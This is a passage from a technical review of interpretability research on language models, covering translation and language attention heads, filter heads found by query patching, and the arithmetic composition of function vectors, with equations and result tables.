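The correct translations fell in rank, again in other languages as well as the one the vector came from and mostly in the middle layers. Scores on eleven multiple-choice test sets hardly changed. The paper reports a largest change of one to two points, but its results include a three-point fall, from 0.73 to 0.70, for Gemma on a set of yes-or-no questions. Three of the sets are in German, Spanish and French, so the models could still read these languages about as well as before.

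This makes it unlikely that the direction is an artefact of the insertion. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction when it translates, because the ablation is also scored by rank, and a fall in rank doesn't show how many translations the model would get wrong.

### Two ways to spoil a translation prompt

A vector that mixes two signals can't show whether different heads supply them. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, addressed this by corrupting their prompts in two ways. They used full sentences and covered 20 translation directions, to and from English for ten languages. Their models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and had between 270 million and 27 billion parameters.

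The intact prompt has five sentences with their translations, marked only with Q and A, and then a new sentence. For English to French, the corrupted versions are:

- **Wrong languages.** Each example has a correct translation, but into some other language, such as Hindi or Russian. The prompt still shows that the answer should mean the same as the question. It no longer shows that the answer should be in French.
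- **Wrong meanings.** Each example has a French sentence that translates something else. The prompt still calls for French, but no longer for a translation.

Patching a head's average output from intact prompts into the first kind of corrupted prompt tests whether the head restores the target language, and patching it into the second kind tests whether the head restores the match in meaning. Lasnier and colleagues call the top heads on the first test "language heads" and those on the second "translation heads".

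Sentences pose a problem that single words don't, since it isn't obvious at which token to measure the effect. They gave the model the correct translation $y$ up to each position $i$ and chose the position where the intact prompt $c$ and the corrupted prompt $\tilde c$ led to the most different predictions:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i})\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid \tilde c, y_{<i})\big)$$

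The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Using only the first token of the answer picked out much the same top heads. This matters for the comparison with function vectors, because researchers nearly always build them at that position.

On each test, only five to ten heads stood out, under 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. The two groups had little in common. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads on each test had a Jaccard index of 0.13, meaning that 13% of the heads on either list were on both. About 23% of each list was therefore also on the other, more than the 5% or so expected by chance.

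### Translating without an instruction

To test whether these heads are enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a single sentence between Q and A, with no examples and no mention of translation or any language. For every token the model generated, they added the average outputs of selected heads at those heads' own layers.

With 1% of the heads from each group, Gemma-3-12B translated from English with an average BLEU score of 34.9. BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. That score matches or beats the same model's score when the prompt explicitly asks for the translation. With five examples in the prompt, the model scored 37.5, but the two numbers are not quite comparable because the 37.5 average includes translation into English, which is usually easier. The result is still much stronger than a rank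 gain, because the model wrote whole sentences that matched reference translations well.

Inserting only one group gave worse scores. The paper illustrates this with five sentences to be translated into French. With translation heads alone, the model translated all five, but only two into French. It translated two others into Chinese and one into Spanish. Both sentences it translated into Chinese are from a news story about China, so the topic may influence the choice of language when there is no language signal. With language heads alone, the model answered two of the sentences with just "Vrai", French for "true".

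However, it translated the other three properly. So although the average scores show that the two signals combine, the language signal can sometimes be enough by itself, probably because French text that follows an English sentence in this layout is likely to be its translation.

Lasnier and colleagues also combined the language heads' outputs from one translation direction with the translation heads' outputs from another. Gemma-3-12B then translated into the language set by the language heads, about as well as before. The main exception was Wolof, in which the model has little ability.

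The heads' output vectors are consistent with this result. Between most translation directions, the top translation head's outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The top language head's outputs were similar mainly when the target language was the same. In Gemma-3-4B, the logit lens decodes the language head's output for French into words like "French", "pour" and "Quebec", and its output for Swahili into "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation head's output decodes to a mixture of scripts with no obvious theme.

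Finally, they set heads to zero while the model followed an explicit instruction to translate. For translation out of English, zeroing 1% of the heads from the language group was enough to stop Gemma-3-12B from keeping to the target language. One sentence began in French, switched to Spanish for a phrase and ended in English. When they zeroed the translation heads instead, quality declined more gradually, and the model often repeated the source or left things out.

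The pattern reversed for translation into English. Removing translation heads damaged the output severely, while removing language heads did less damage and left the output in English, presumably because the model writes English by default. Removing the same number of random heads did not have these effects. The double dissociation therefore holds fairly well for translation out of English, but the language heads seem to matter mostly when the model has to write in another language.

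### Which translation heads depends on the comparison

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for translation heads using path patching. Unlike ordinary activation patching, this method follows the effect of one component on another and keeps the remaining activations as they were. They started from prompts that Llama 2 (7B) answered correctly, such as one with the English word "cloud" followed by the Chinese name for the Chinese language. They then replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt that had "Nothing" in place of the language name, and measured how much the score of the right answer changed.

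They agree with Lasnier and colleagues that few heads matter and that translation directions share them. Fewer than 5% of heads changed the score by more than 1%, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Directions with a language in common shared over 60% of these heads, and opposite directions, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared over 70%. Disabling the important heads sharply reduced the accuracy of English-to-Chinese translation, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than about two percentage points.

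But their test doesn't separate language from meaning, because deleting the name of the language removes both the target language and most of the evidence that the prompt is about translation. When Lasnier and colleagues ran their two tests on the same model, four of the top five heads from the path-patching study were language heads. Only the eighth-ranked head was among their leading translation heads. The path-patching study's top head, which is in the last layer, had almost no effect in their tests. It may respond to the name of a language, which their prompts don't contain.

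Zhang and colleagues classify heads by whether they attend to the word to be translated, to language names and punctuation, or to neighboring tokens. These groups don't fully match those of Lasnier and colleagues, so a head's attention pattern isn't enough to determine what its output does. For example, Zhang and colleagues link head 26 in layer 16 to the arrival of information about the source word, but Lasnier and colleagues count it as a language head.

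The two studies of meaning also disagree about how the model gets from one language to the other. Zhang and colleagues compared the MLPs' contributions with word vectors from the output layer as the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese. In layers 16 to 26, the closest match was in English, so they infer that the model translates through English. Dumas and colleagues favor a representation that belongs to no language. Both could be right if the shared representation is closer to English because English dominates the training data. Similarity to an English word doesn't show that the model uses that word as an intermediate step.

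Zhang and colleagues selected heads using English-to-Chinese translation, fine-tuned only those heads, and measured translation into Czech. The BLEU score rose from 4.4 to 20.8, slightly above the 20.2 from fine-tuning the whole model. This suggests that the heads serve other languages too, but fine-tuning an equally large set of randomly chosen components gave 15.8, so about 70% of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right heads.

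Fine-tuning the whole model on translations hardly changed which heads mattered, but further pretraining on a billion tokens of general text changed this considerably. So a vector from a base model has a reasonable chance of working in a version fine-tuned for the same purpose. Similar head scores don't guarantee this, because the later layers must also respond to the vector in the same way.

### How a Spanish vector can help other languages

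The results seem to conflict. An English-Spanish vector made GPT-J write Spanish, but according to Laiyk and colleagues, a vector from one language pair promotes translations into ten languages. The experiments differ in what they insert, where they insert it and what they count:

| Study | Inserted | Models | Receiving prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Sum of head outputs | GPT-J for the Spanish text | English sentences without examples | Text the model writes |
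| Nadaf | Difference between whole states | Six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | A word in a template with a keyword for the task | Correct Spanish word in the output |
| Laiyk and colleagues | Sum of head outputs | Three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters | A single English word | Rank of the correct word in ten languages |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Outputs of two groups of heads, each at its own layer | Mainly Gemma-3-12B | A single English sentence | Quality of the full translation |

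Much of the conflict comes from the last column. A vector can raise the rank of many tokens at once, though only one can be the model's first choice. Suppose it moves the Spanish word for "password" from rank 20 to rank 1 and the Russian word from rank 2,000 to rank 50. The model writes the Spanish word, but the Russian word has also risen 1,950 places, so both papers would report a success.

A simple way to picture such a vector is as a sum,

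$$v_{\text{English}\to X} \approx m + s_X$$

where $m$ promotes words with the meaning of the query in any language and $s_X$ promotes language $X$. With the English-Spanish vector, $m$ raises all the translations and $s_{\text{Spanish}}$ puts the Spanish one ahead. None of the studies shows that the vectors divide exactly like this, but the recombined signals in Gemma-3-12B come close to a direct demonstration for separate heads.

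How heads are selected helps explain why $m$ should be large. Todd and colleagues, like Laiyk and colleagues, score heads on shuffled-label prompts, the word-level version of the wrong-meaning corruption. The shuffled outputs are still in the target language, so heads that restore the match in meaning score higher. This would also explain why the French vector in GPT-J decodes to nonsense, as the translation head's output does in Gemma.

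The vector can still encode Spanish, because the score affects only which heads are included, not their activations. The selected heads read mostly from the example outputs, which are all Spanish here, so their average activations can retain the language. The five French examples suggest that the translation signal alone produces a translation in some language, so even a weak Spanish component could be enough to determine which one.

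If the strength of that push varies between models, the same method could produce fluent Spanish in one model and a mix of languages in another. Accuracy in Spanish would be low in the second model even though the vector carried most of the translation task. This might contribute to the weak results that Da Silva and colleagues found in many models for translation out of English, although a poor command of the target language would produce the same results. Nadaf's Spanish vectors did well in some newer models, but the keyword in the prompt may have supplied the target language.

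*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), a study of steering a model's output language, isolates a language by averaging a model's states over the same texts in many languages and subtracting this average from the states for one of them. For translation vectors, the average over many target languages would estimate $m$, and subtracting it from the Spanish vector would estimate $s_{\text{Spanish}}$. If the sum $m + s_{\text{Spanish}}$ describes the Spanish vector well, adding $m$ to the model's activations on a prompt that names Russian should improve Russian translations, and replacing $s_{\text{Spanish}}$ with $s_{\text{Russian}}$ should change the output language to Russian even if the prompt doesn't name it.

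Until someone measures accuracy in this way, the rank gains show only that a Spanish vector makes Russian translations more likely. The sentence experiments support a stronger claim, but only about the translation heads: their outputs from one language pair can help produce full translations into a different target language if a separate signal sets that language.

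## Moving a head's query to a new list

In the translation experiments, researchers moved vectors that heads or whole layers had already written. Moving a head's query should carry over the search rather than its result. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this on tasks in which a model has to pick something from a list, such as the one fruit among several objects. Programmers call this filtering, which means keeping only the items in a collection that meet a condition. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a small set of heads, which they call filter heads, carry the condition in their queries.

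### From the vehicle to the fruit

One source prompt lists a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance, then asks for the fruit. The receiving prompt lists a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and asks for the vehicle. The model is Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. At the last token, head 19 in layer 35 attends mostly to the item that fits the question, which is the cherry in the first prompt and the scooter in the second.

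Sen Sharma and colleagues then save the head's query from the last token of the first prompt, $q_{\text{src}}$, and run the second prompt with this query in place of the head's own. The head's output becomes

$$a'_t = \sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{src}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_O W_V h_i$$

Only the query differs from the normal formula. The keys $k_i$ and the states $h_i$ still come from the second prompt, so the head can't retrieve the cherry and attends to the peach instead.

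A simplified example shows why. Suppose queries and keys have only two coordinates, one for fruit and one for vehicles, and scores aren't divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The peach has the key $(1, 0)$, the scooter $(0, 1)$, and the other three items $(0, 0)$. With the query $(0, 4)$, the scooter scores 4 and everything else scores 0, so the softmax gives the scooter 93% of the attention. With the query $(4, 0)$, the peach gets 93% instead.

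Real heads come surprisingly close to this picture. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for filter heads in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. For each category, they compared how queries line up with the keys of matching items and with those of all other items:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

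In Llama, a single direction was enough to describe this difference for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries). When Lee and colleagues swapped two items' keys along these five directions, much but not all of the attention moved from one item to the other, so the heads must also use other information to find the right item.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the keys. After moving the query, they swapped the keys of the item the query should find (the peach in this example) with those of an item that fits neither question (the watch). The model then chose the item that had received the first item's keys in 432 of 552 cases. So the query holds the condition, the keys hold each item's category, and the choice depends on the match between them.

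### Learning which heads to patch

Moving one head's query is usually not enough to change the model's answer, because other filter heads still search for the vehicle and backup heads may compensate. The researchers therefore looked for a set of heads that works together, instead of ranking heads one at a time by their average indirect effect. They gave each head $j$ in layer $\ell$ a switch $m_{\ell j}$, which is 1 if the head receives the source query and 0 if it keeps its own:

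$$q_{\ell j} \leftarrow m_{\ell j}\, q^{\text{src}}_{\ell j} + (1 - m_{\ell j})\, q^{\text{dest}}_{\ell j}$$

Together the switches form a mask over all the heads in the model. Training adjusts the mask on 1,024 examples to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathrm{logit}(c_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{c \ne c_{\text{targ}}} \mathrm{logit}(c) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the list in the receiving prompt and $c_{\text{targ}}$ is the item in it that answers the source question. The logit is the model's raw score for a word before the softmax. The first two terms favor a large gap between the target's logit and the average logit of the other items, and the third adds a penalty for every head switched on. With $\lambda = 0.02$, a head is worth including only if it widens the gap by more than 0.02.

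Gradient descent can't directly train a switch that is either 0 or 1, because it relies on small adjustments and a small adjustment doesn't change the switch. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which selects heads with a similar mask, uses a straight-through estimator to avoid this problem. The model runs with switches made by rounding continuous numbers, while training adjusts those numbers as if they had not been rounded.

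For picking an object by type, the learned mask selected 79 heads, about 1.5% of the model's total. Patching only the query of head 19 in layer 35 raises the target's logit by 3.5, by far the largest effect of any single head. The next best head raises it by about 1.4, and many others raise it by less than 0.1. A few lower it slightly when patched alone, so they presumably help only in combination or by suppressing wrong items. The learned mask also did better than the simpler methods of choosing 79 heads by their individual effects or by how strongly they attend to the right item.

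Sen Sharma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.02 because it gave the best transfer in Llama, and then kept that value for the other models. Lower values include heads that add noise, and higher values remove heads that the transfer depends on.

### The causality score

To measure the transfer, they patch all the selected heads at once and check which item on the list the model now considers most likely:

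$$c^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{c \in \mathcal{C}} P_{\text{patched}}(c)$$

A trial succeeds if $c^* = c_{\text{targ}}$, and the causality score is the share of trials that succeed, normally over 512 pairs of prompts. The model must answer the unpatched prompts correctly, and the answers to the source prompt, the receiving prompt and the patched prompt must all differ. A model therefore scores zero if the new query never changes its answer or if it always repeats the source answer.

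The score compares only the items on the list, so it doesn't show whether the model would write the target rather than a word outside the list. The change in the target's logit is some evidence that it would. For object types, the logit rises by 9.03 on average, which multiplies the target's odds by about 8,000 against any word whose logit stays the same.

Two details of the procedure raise the scores. The researchers patch the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model may begin filtering at "Answer" and pass the result on. Patching only the colon lowers the score for object types slightly, from 0.863 to 0.819. They also average the query over several versions of the source prompt, with the right answer at a different place in the list each time. This raises the scores by 7 to 10 points, because without averaging the patched model sometimes picks the item in the position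 where the source answer was.

The position probably gets into the query because the filter heads are spread over many layers. A head in layer 37 computes its query from a state that already includes the results of the filter heads in layer 35, so the query can contain part of the answer from the source prompt as well as the question.

The query doesn't need an example answer in the source prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues checked whether it might stand for "something like a cherry" instead of "a fruit" by using source prompts that ask for a fruit but list none. Causality was still 0.80.

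They also moved the heads' outputs between two prompts that listed the same items in different orders. This raised the logits of both the source answer and the item now in its old position. The outputs seem to encode both the answer's identity and its position, although the researchers call this result somewhat inconclusive. Either way, the output is tied to a particular list in a way that the query is not.

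### Which conditions transfer

The 79 heads come from a search that used only object types. The table shows how well moving their queries works for other conditions, along with the results for Gemma-2-27B, for which the researchers ran a separate search. The reminder is a line before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people":

| The question asks for | Llama-3.3-70B | With reminder | Gemma-2-27B | With reminder |
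|---|---|---|---|---|
| A type of object | 0.863 | – | 0.824 | – |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | – | 0.770 | – |
| The country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| A person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| A rhyming word | 0.041 | – | 0.018 | 0.037 |

Professions transfer almost as well as object types, which is strong evidence that the heads are not specific to objects. Llama answers at least 99% of the nationality and landmark questions correctly without patching, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the lower scores in those categories. A more likely reason is that the keys don't always contain the relevant fact. A query for "Chinese" can find Jet Li only if the state at his name already encodes his nationality, and the reminder makes the model more likely to recall this while it processes the list. The reminder raises Llama's scores by about 10 points,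 which fits this explanation, but most of the gap remains.

Rhymes hardly transfer, so Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that filter heads handle meaning, not sound. But they tested heads selected for object types, so other heads could still carry a rhyme in their queries. Finding out would require a mask trained on rhymes.

Longer lists cause few problems. With seven wrong items on the list, causality in Llama is still close to 0.8. Layout also matters little. In Gemma, the scores stay between 0.799 and 0.826 whether the query moves between single-line lists, between bulleted lists, or from one format to the other.

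Queries also transfer between languages. Gemma's scores range from 0.760 to 0.852 across all pairs of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and a query from an English prompt works slightly better in a Thai prompt than in another English one. This is an easier test than inducing a translation, because the receiving list already contains the answer in the right language and the query only has to supply the category.

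The smaller models tested do about as well as the larger ones on this basic task. Causality for object types is 0.856 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.826 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that the mechanism becomes more portable in larger models, but they base this on transfer between different tasks. On objects and professions, Gemma-2-9B does at least as well as the larger Gemma model.

### From selecting to counting

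Sen Sharma and colleagues used six tasks that differ in what the model does with the items it has filtered: naming the matching item, giving its letter in a multiple-choice list, naming the first match, naming the last match, counting the matches, and saying whether any item matches. They trained a separate mask for each task and tested whether its heads also work in the other tasks. They also moved queries between tasks. For example, moving a query from a prompt that asks the model to find the fruit into one that asks for the number of vehicles should make the model return the number of fruits.

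The four selection tasks largely share the same heads, with causality of at least 0.70 in most combinations (heads from the multiple-choice task are the exception). Heads from the selection tasks do not work for counting, but heads from the counting task partly work for selection. Counting may therefore use some of the same heads plus others that the search did not find. Even the heads found for checking whether a match exists have little effect on that task.

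Queries transfer slightly less well between tasks than the choice of heads does, and much less well for the tasks of finding the first or last match. Those two tasks use many of the same heads as the others and work well on their own, but their queries seem to mix "fruit" with "first" or "last". A query from one task may therefore not work in another, even if both tasks use the same heads.

To see which tasks depend on filter heads, the researchers disabled each task's own set by letting these heads read only the token that marks the start of the text. The figures are accuracy in Llama on questions that it otherwise answers correctly:

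| Task | Heads disabled | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the match | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| First match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check for a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Selection clearly depends on these heads. For naming the match, 22.5% accuracy is about what guessing among four or five items would give. In the multiple-choice task, accuracy is far below chance, so disabling the heads must do more than remove the condition. Perhaps the model also needs them to give a valid letter.

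Counting and checking remain almost intact, so the model must find the matches in some other way. It could compare the items with the category before it reaches the last token. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found that a model that answers questions about images makes this kind of early comparison. The model matches the requested shape against the image at the word for the shape in the question, several tokens before the answer. When they moved the queries of eight heads at that word from one prompt to another, the model found the first prompt's shape in the second prompt's image in 81.0% of cases. Patching or disabling heads only at the end of the prompt would miss this step.

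Filter heads are mostly not function-vector heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues picked 79 of each in Llama, only seven heads were in both sets. Moving the queries of the function-vector heads gave a causality of 0.002, but this doesn't fairly test what those heads carry, because function vectors consist of head outputs. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy to 88.3%, so they contribute something to the task, possibly the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend more to clear examples than to ambiguous ones. They traced this to the examples' keys by changing the keys while keeping the last token's query fixed.

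### When the question comes first

In all these prompts, the list comes before the question. Llama answers 99.3% of prompts correctly in either order, but when both prompts put the question first, moving the query has almost no effect.

The order matters because a token's state can depend only on the tokens before it. If the question comes last, the state for "peach" can't reflect it, and the model has to compare the items with the condition afterwards. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes the list and store the result in the item's state as what Sen Sharma and colleagues call a flag. They call the first strategy lazy and the second eager, after programming languages that compute a value only when it is needed or as soon as possible.

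To test whether such flags exist, they replaced each item's states, at every layer, with states recorded from the same word in a text that asked no question, which would remove any flags. Llama's accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last. Since 46.1% is well above guessing, the model can probably still make some use of the lazy route without the flags.

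The researchers then flagged a wrong item. Suppose a prompt first asks for the vehicle in the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". They replaced the states of "Monkey" with those from a prompt that asks for the animal in the same list, so that "Monkey" carried a flag. They took the states of every other item from prompts in which that item was not the answer. At the same time, they copied the state of the last two tokens, at a single layer, from a prompt that asks for the fruit. The model could now answer "Truck" based on the prompt's own question, "Peach" based on the copied state, or "Monkey" based on the flag.

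When the copied state came from an early or middle layer, Llama consistently chose the monkey, although neither prompt had asked for an animal. When the question came last, copying the state changed almost nothing. An item's state can therefore determine the answer when the question comes first. It is less certain that the state contains a simple yes-or-no flag, because it could instead contain a trace of the question about animals, which later layers then match with "Monkey".

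The Gemma results show how the order affects each side of the transfer:

| Query comes from a prompt with | Receiving prompt: question last | Receiving prompt: question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The bottom row makes sense if the last token's query in a question-first prompt mainly searches for a flag. Such a query would be much the same for fruits and vehicles. In another question-first prompt, it would lead the head to the item already flagged there, so nothing would change. In a question-last prompt, there would be no flag to find. The score of 0.190 suggests that the query still contains a little information about the category, and Llama's score of 0.398 for the same transfer suggests that its query contains more.

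A query from a question-last prompt specifies the category, and in Gemma it changes the answer in 41.2% of question-first prompts despite the flags. Both strategies therefore seem to operate at the same time in these prompts, with the flags usually having more influence.

Work on a different task also suggests that when the question comes last, models wait for it before searching for the answer. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them, and then asked what one box contained. They trained simple classifiers to read the contents of the boxes from CodeLlama-13B's state at the last token. These classifiers were nearly 90% accurate for the box in question, but less than 30% accurate at locating objects across all the boxes. The model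 evidently gathers the information about a box after the question identifies it. However, removing an object leaves a tag that suppresses it as an answer, so a model can combine a late search with tags it made earlier.

A transfer can therefore fail even if the moved signal carries the task and the receiving model can do the task, because the receiving prompt may lead the model to do it another way. An experimenter could not tell from accuracy alone that Llama filters differently depending on whether the question comes before or after the list. The filter heads are reusable only within one way of filtering. Disabling them to stop a model from selecting a certain kind of item would probably work when the question comes last, but the model might still select that kind of item when the question comes first.

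## Adding and subtracting function vectors

Filter heads find an item in a list without changing it. Many tasks add a second step. For example, a model may have to choose the last country in a list and then name its capital. If the model handles the two steps with separable parts, adding and subtracting the vectors for simpler tasks should produce a vector for the combined task, without any examples of that task. Todd and colleagues tested this on eight combined tasks.

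### The capital of the last country

Their illustration uses the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Choosing an item and deciding what to do with it gives four tasks:

| | Copy it | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for three of these tasks and calculated the fourth:

$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

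The subtraction removes what the new task should not contain. Suppose each vector is a sum of one part for the position, one for the operation and a part $c$ that all list prompts share, such as their layout. Then

$$(\text{last} + \text{copy} + c) + (\text{first} + \text{capital} + c) - (\text{first} + \text{copy} + c) = \text{last} + \text{capital} + c$$

This works only if "last" contributes the same thing whether the model copies the item or names its capital. If the model represents "capital of the last item" partly as a single unit, the sum will miss that part.

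Todd and colleagues added the composed vector to prompts containing only a list. They compared it with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with ten such examples in the prompt. Unlike in their main tests, they counted all lists, including those that the model gets wrong with ten examples, so a vector can beat the examples. Each cell gives accuracy with ten examples, with the direct vector and with the composed vector:

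| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.32 / 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.73 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.91 / 0.94 |
| First letter, capitalized | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.34 / 0.34 |
| Capitalized word | 0.91 / 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.95 |
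| Past tense | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 / 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Antonym | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| English-French | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector outperforms prompting with ten examples on three tasks, most clearly on capitals. It does worse on the other five, and on French, past tenses, plurals and antonyms it reaches at most a third of the few-shot score. Surprisingly, it beats the direct vector on every task except French. Perhaps GPT-J forms only a weak signal for difficult combinations, so combining vectors from the simpler tasks works better.

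The Llama results don't show a steady trend. On capitals, the 13-billion-parameter model is far better than GPT-J when given ten examples, but its composed vector is worse than GPT-J's and only half as accurate as its own direct vector. In the 70-billion version, the composed vector always matches the direct one or beats it by at most 0.08. A comparison of two sizes can't establish that scale explains the difference between the two Llama models.

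A composed vector can score low because the arithmetic fails or because function vectors work poorly for the task itself. On French, the 70-billion-parameter model scores 0.17 with the composed vector and 0.84 with examples. The direct vector scores only 0.13, so the low score comes from function vectors inducing French poorly in this model, even for single words, rather than from the arithmetic. On capitals, composition does fail in the 13-billion-parameter model, because the direct vector works there and the sum doesn't.

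The scores count only correct answers. It would help to know whether the wrong answers were "Rome", which would mean the model chose the wrong item, or "France", which would mean it failed to convert the country to its capital. Testing a plain country-capital vector on the same lists would be a useful control. If a model tends to pick the last item anyway because it is the nearest, that vector might score well without any signal for "last".

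### Why choosing and transforming may combine

Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it are separate components of a task, with complementary mechanisms. Few of the filter heads are also function-vector heads, which is consistent with this. If the two steps also happen at different depths, one vector can carry signals for both without them interfering in the same layers.

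In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such an order in 15 two-step tasks, such as turning "fast" into "Slow" (antonym, then capital letter). They gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters five examples of a combination and blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. The models often gave an intermediate answer such as "slow" when the block started in the middle layers, and the final answer when it started later. They had evidently extracted the rule for one step at an earlier layer than the rule for the other. The logit lens shows a similar order in the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked to write a country's capital city in lower case, the ordinary spelling peaks in the middle layers and the lower-case spelling overtakes it a few layers later.

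They also did the reverse of composition. They averaged a model's whole state over prompts for a combination, put it into zero-shot prompts for each single step, and measured how much of the gain from five examples it recovered. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Combination | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Last item, then capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last item, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |
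| Adjective from a list, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Antonym, then capital letter | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The state scores high on the transformation and low on the choice, but the low scores may mean that it carries both steps. If the prompt contains a single country, "take the last item" has no effect, so a state that carries both steps can still score perfectly on naming the capital. If the prompt asks only for the last item, the same state may make the model name that item's capital, which counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues also used the best layer for each step separately, so the two scores in a row may come from different states.

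All eight of Todd and colleagues' combinations pair a choice with a transformation, so they do not show whether adding an antonym vector to a Spanish vector would produce Spanish antonyms. In that case the second step needs the result of the first, and prompting experiments give some reason to doubt that it would work. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested prompts that contained separate examples of two simple tasks and a query that required both. When asked to replace words with their opposites and swap their order, models tended only to replace them. More examples of one simple task made the model more likely to do that task alone, while examples of the full combination helped.

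Producing several answers in a row poses a different problem. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that a task vector taken from the colon before the first answer was not enough to get a model through the later subtasks. Inserting more vectors at the commas before those answers helped, but accuracy stayed below that for single tasks. Some combinations of tasks may need a sequence of vectors inserted at different tokens, which a sum inserted at one token cannot replace.

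### Choosing by grammar: negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether a vector can encode the task of finding the words that a "not" applies to. They didn't add or subtract vectors, but the task is compositional in a more demanding sense. The last item in a list is always in the same place, whereas finding the words that a "not" applies to requires a model to analyse how the parts of a new sentence fit together.

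The experiments used sentences from reviews, including product reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". In an easy task, the model had to give the negation word. In a harder one, it had to give the part of the sentence that the negation affects, in one of three formats: writing out the words, putting them in brackets, or giving only the last word of that part ("often"). The models were GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba.

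On queries that the models answered correctly with ten examples, vectors for finding the negation word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen, similar to the results for antonyms. Vectors for finding the words affected by the negation reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the format and method. Task vectors tended to do better than function vectors. The researchers suggest that the models may have difficulty extracting answers of several tokens or learning the concept of scope from examples. The poor results in the last-word format suggest that answer length is not the whole explanation.

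The models perform poorly on this task. With ten examples, GPT-J gave the last affected word in 24.5% of cases and Qwen in 32.6%, while a simple baseline reached 56.9%. The filter removes the queries they got wrong, but they could have used a shortcut to get the rest right. The weak transfer may therefore mean that there was no clear scope signal to extract, and it is weak evidence about whether clear signals combine.

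### Several tasks held at once

A sum of vectors could also produce a mixture, with some probability on "Rome" and some on "France" but little on "Paris". Models can produce such mixtures when a prompt combines tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. One prompt contained sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama put 52% of the probability on the correct answer in digits, 13% on it in English, 11% in French and 22% in Spanish. The models clearly had preferences, since each form had the same number of examples, but they still gave probability to several tasks. Even a small GPT-2 trained on prompts with only one task each divided its predictions between two tasks when a prompt mixed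 them.

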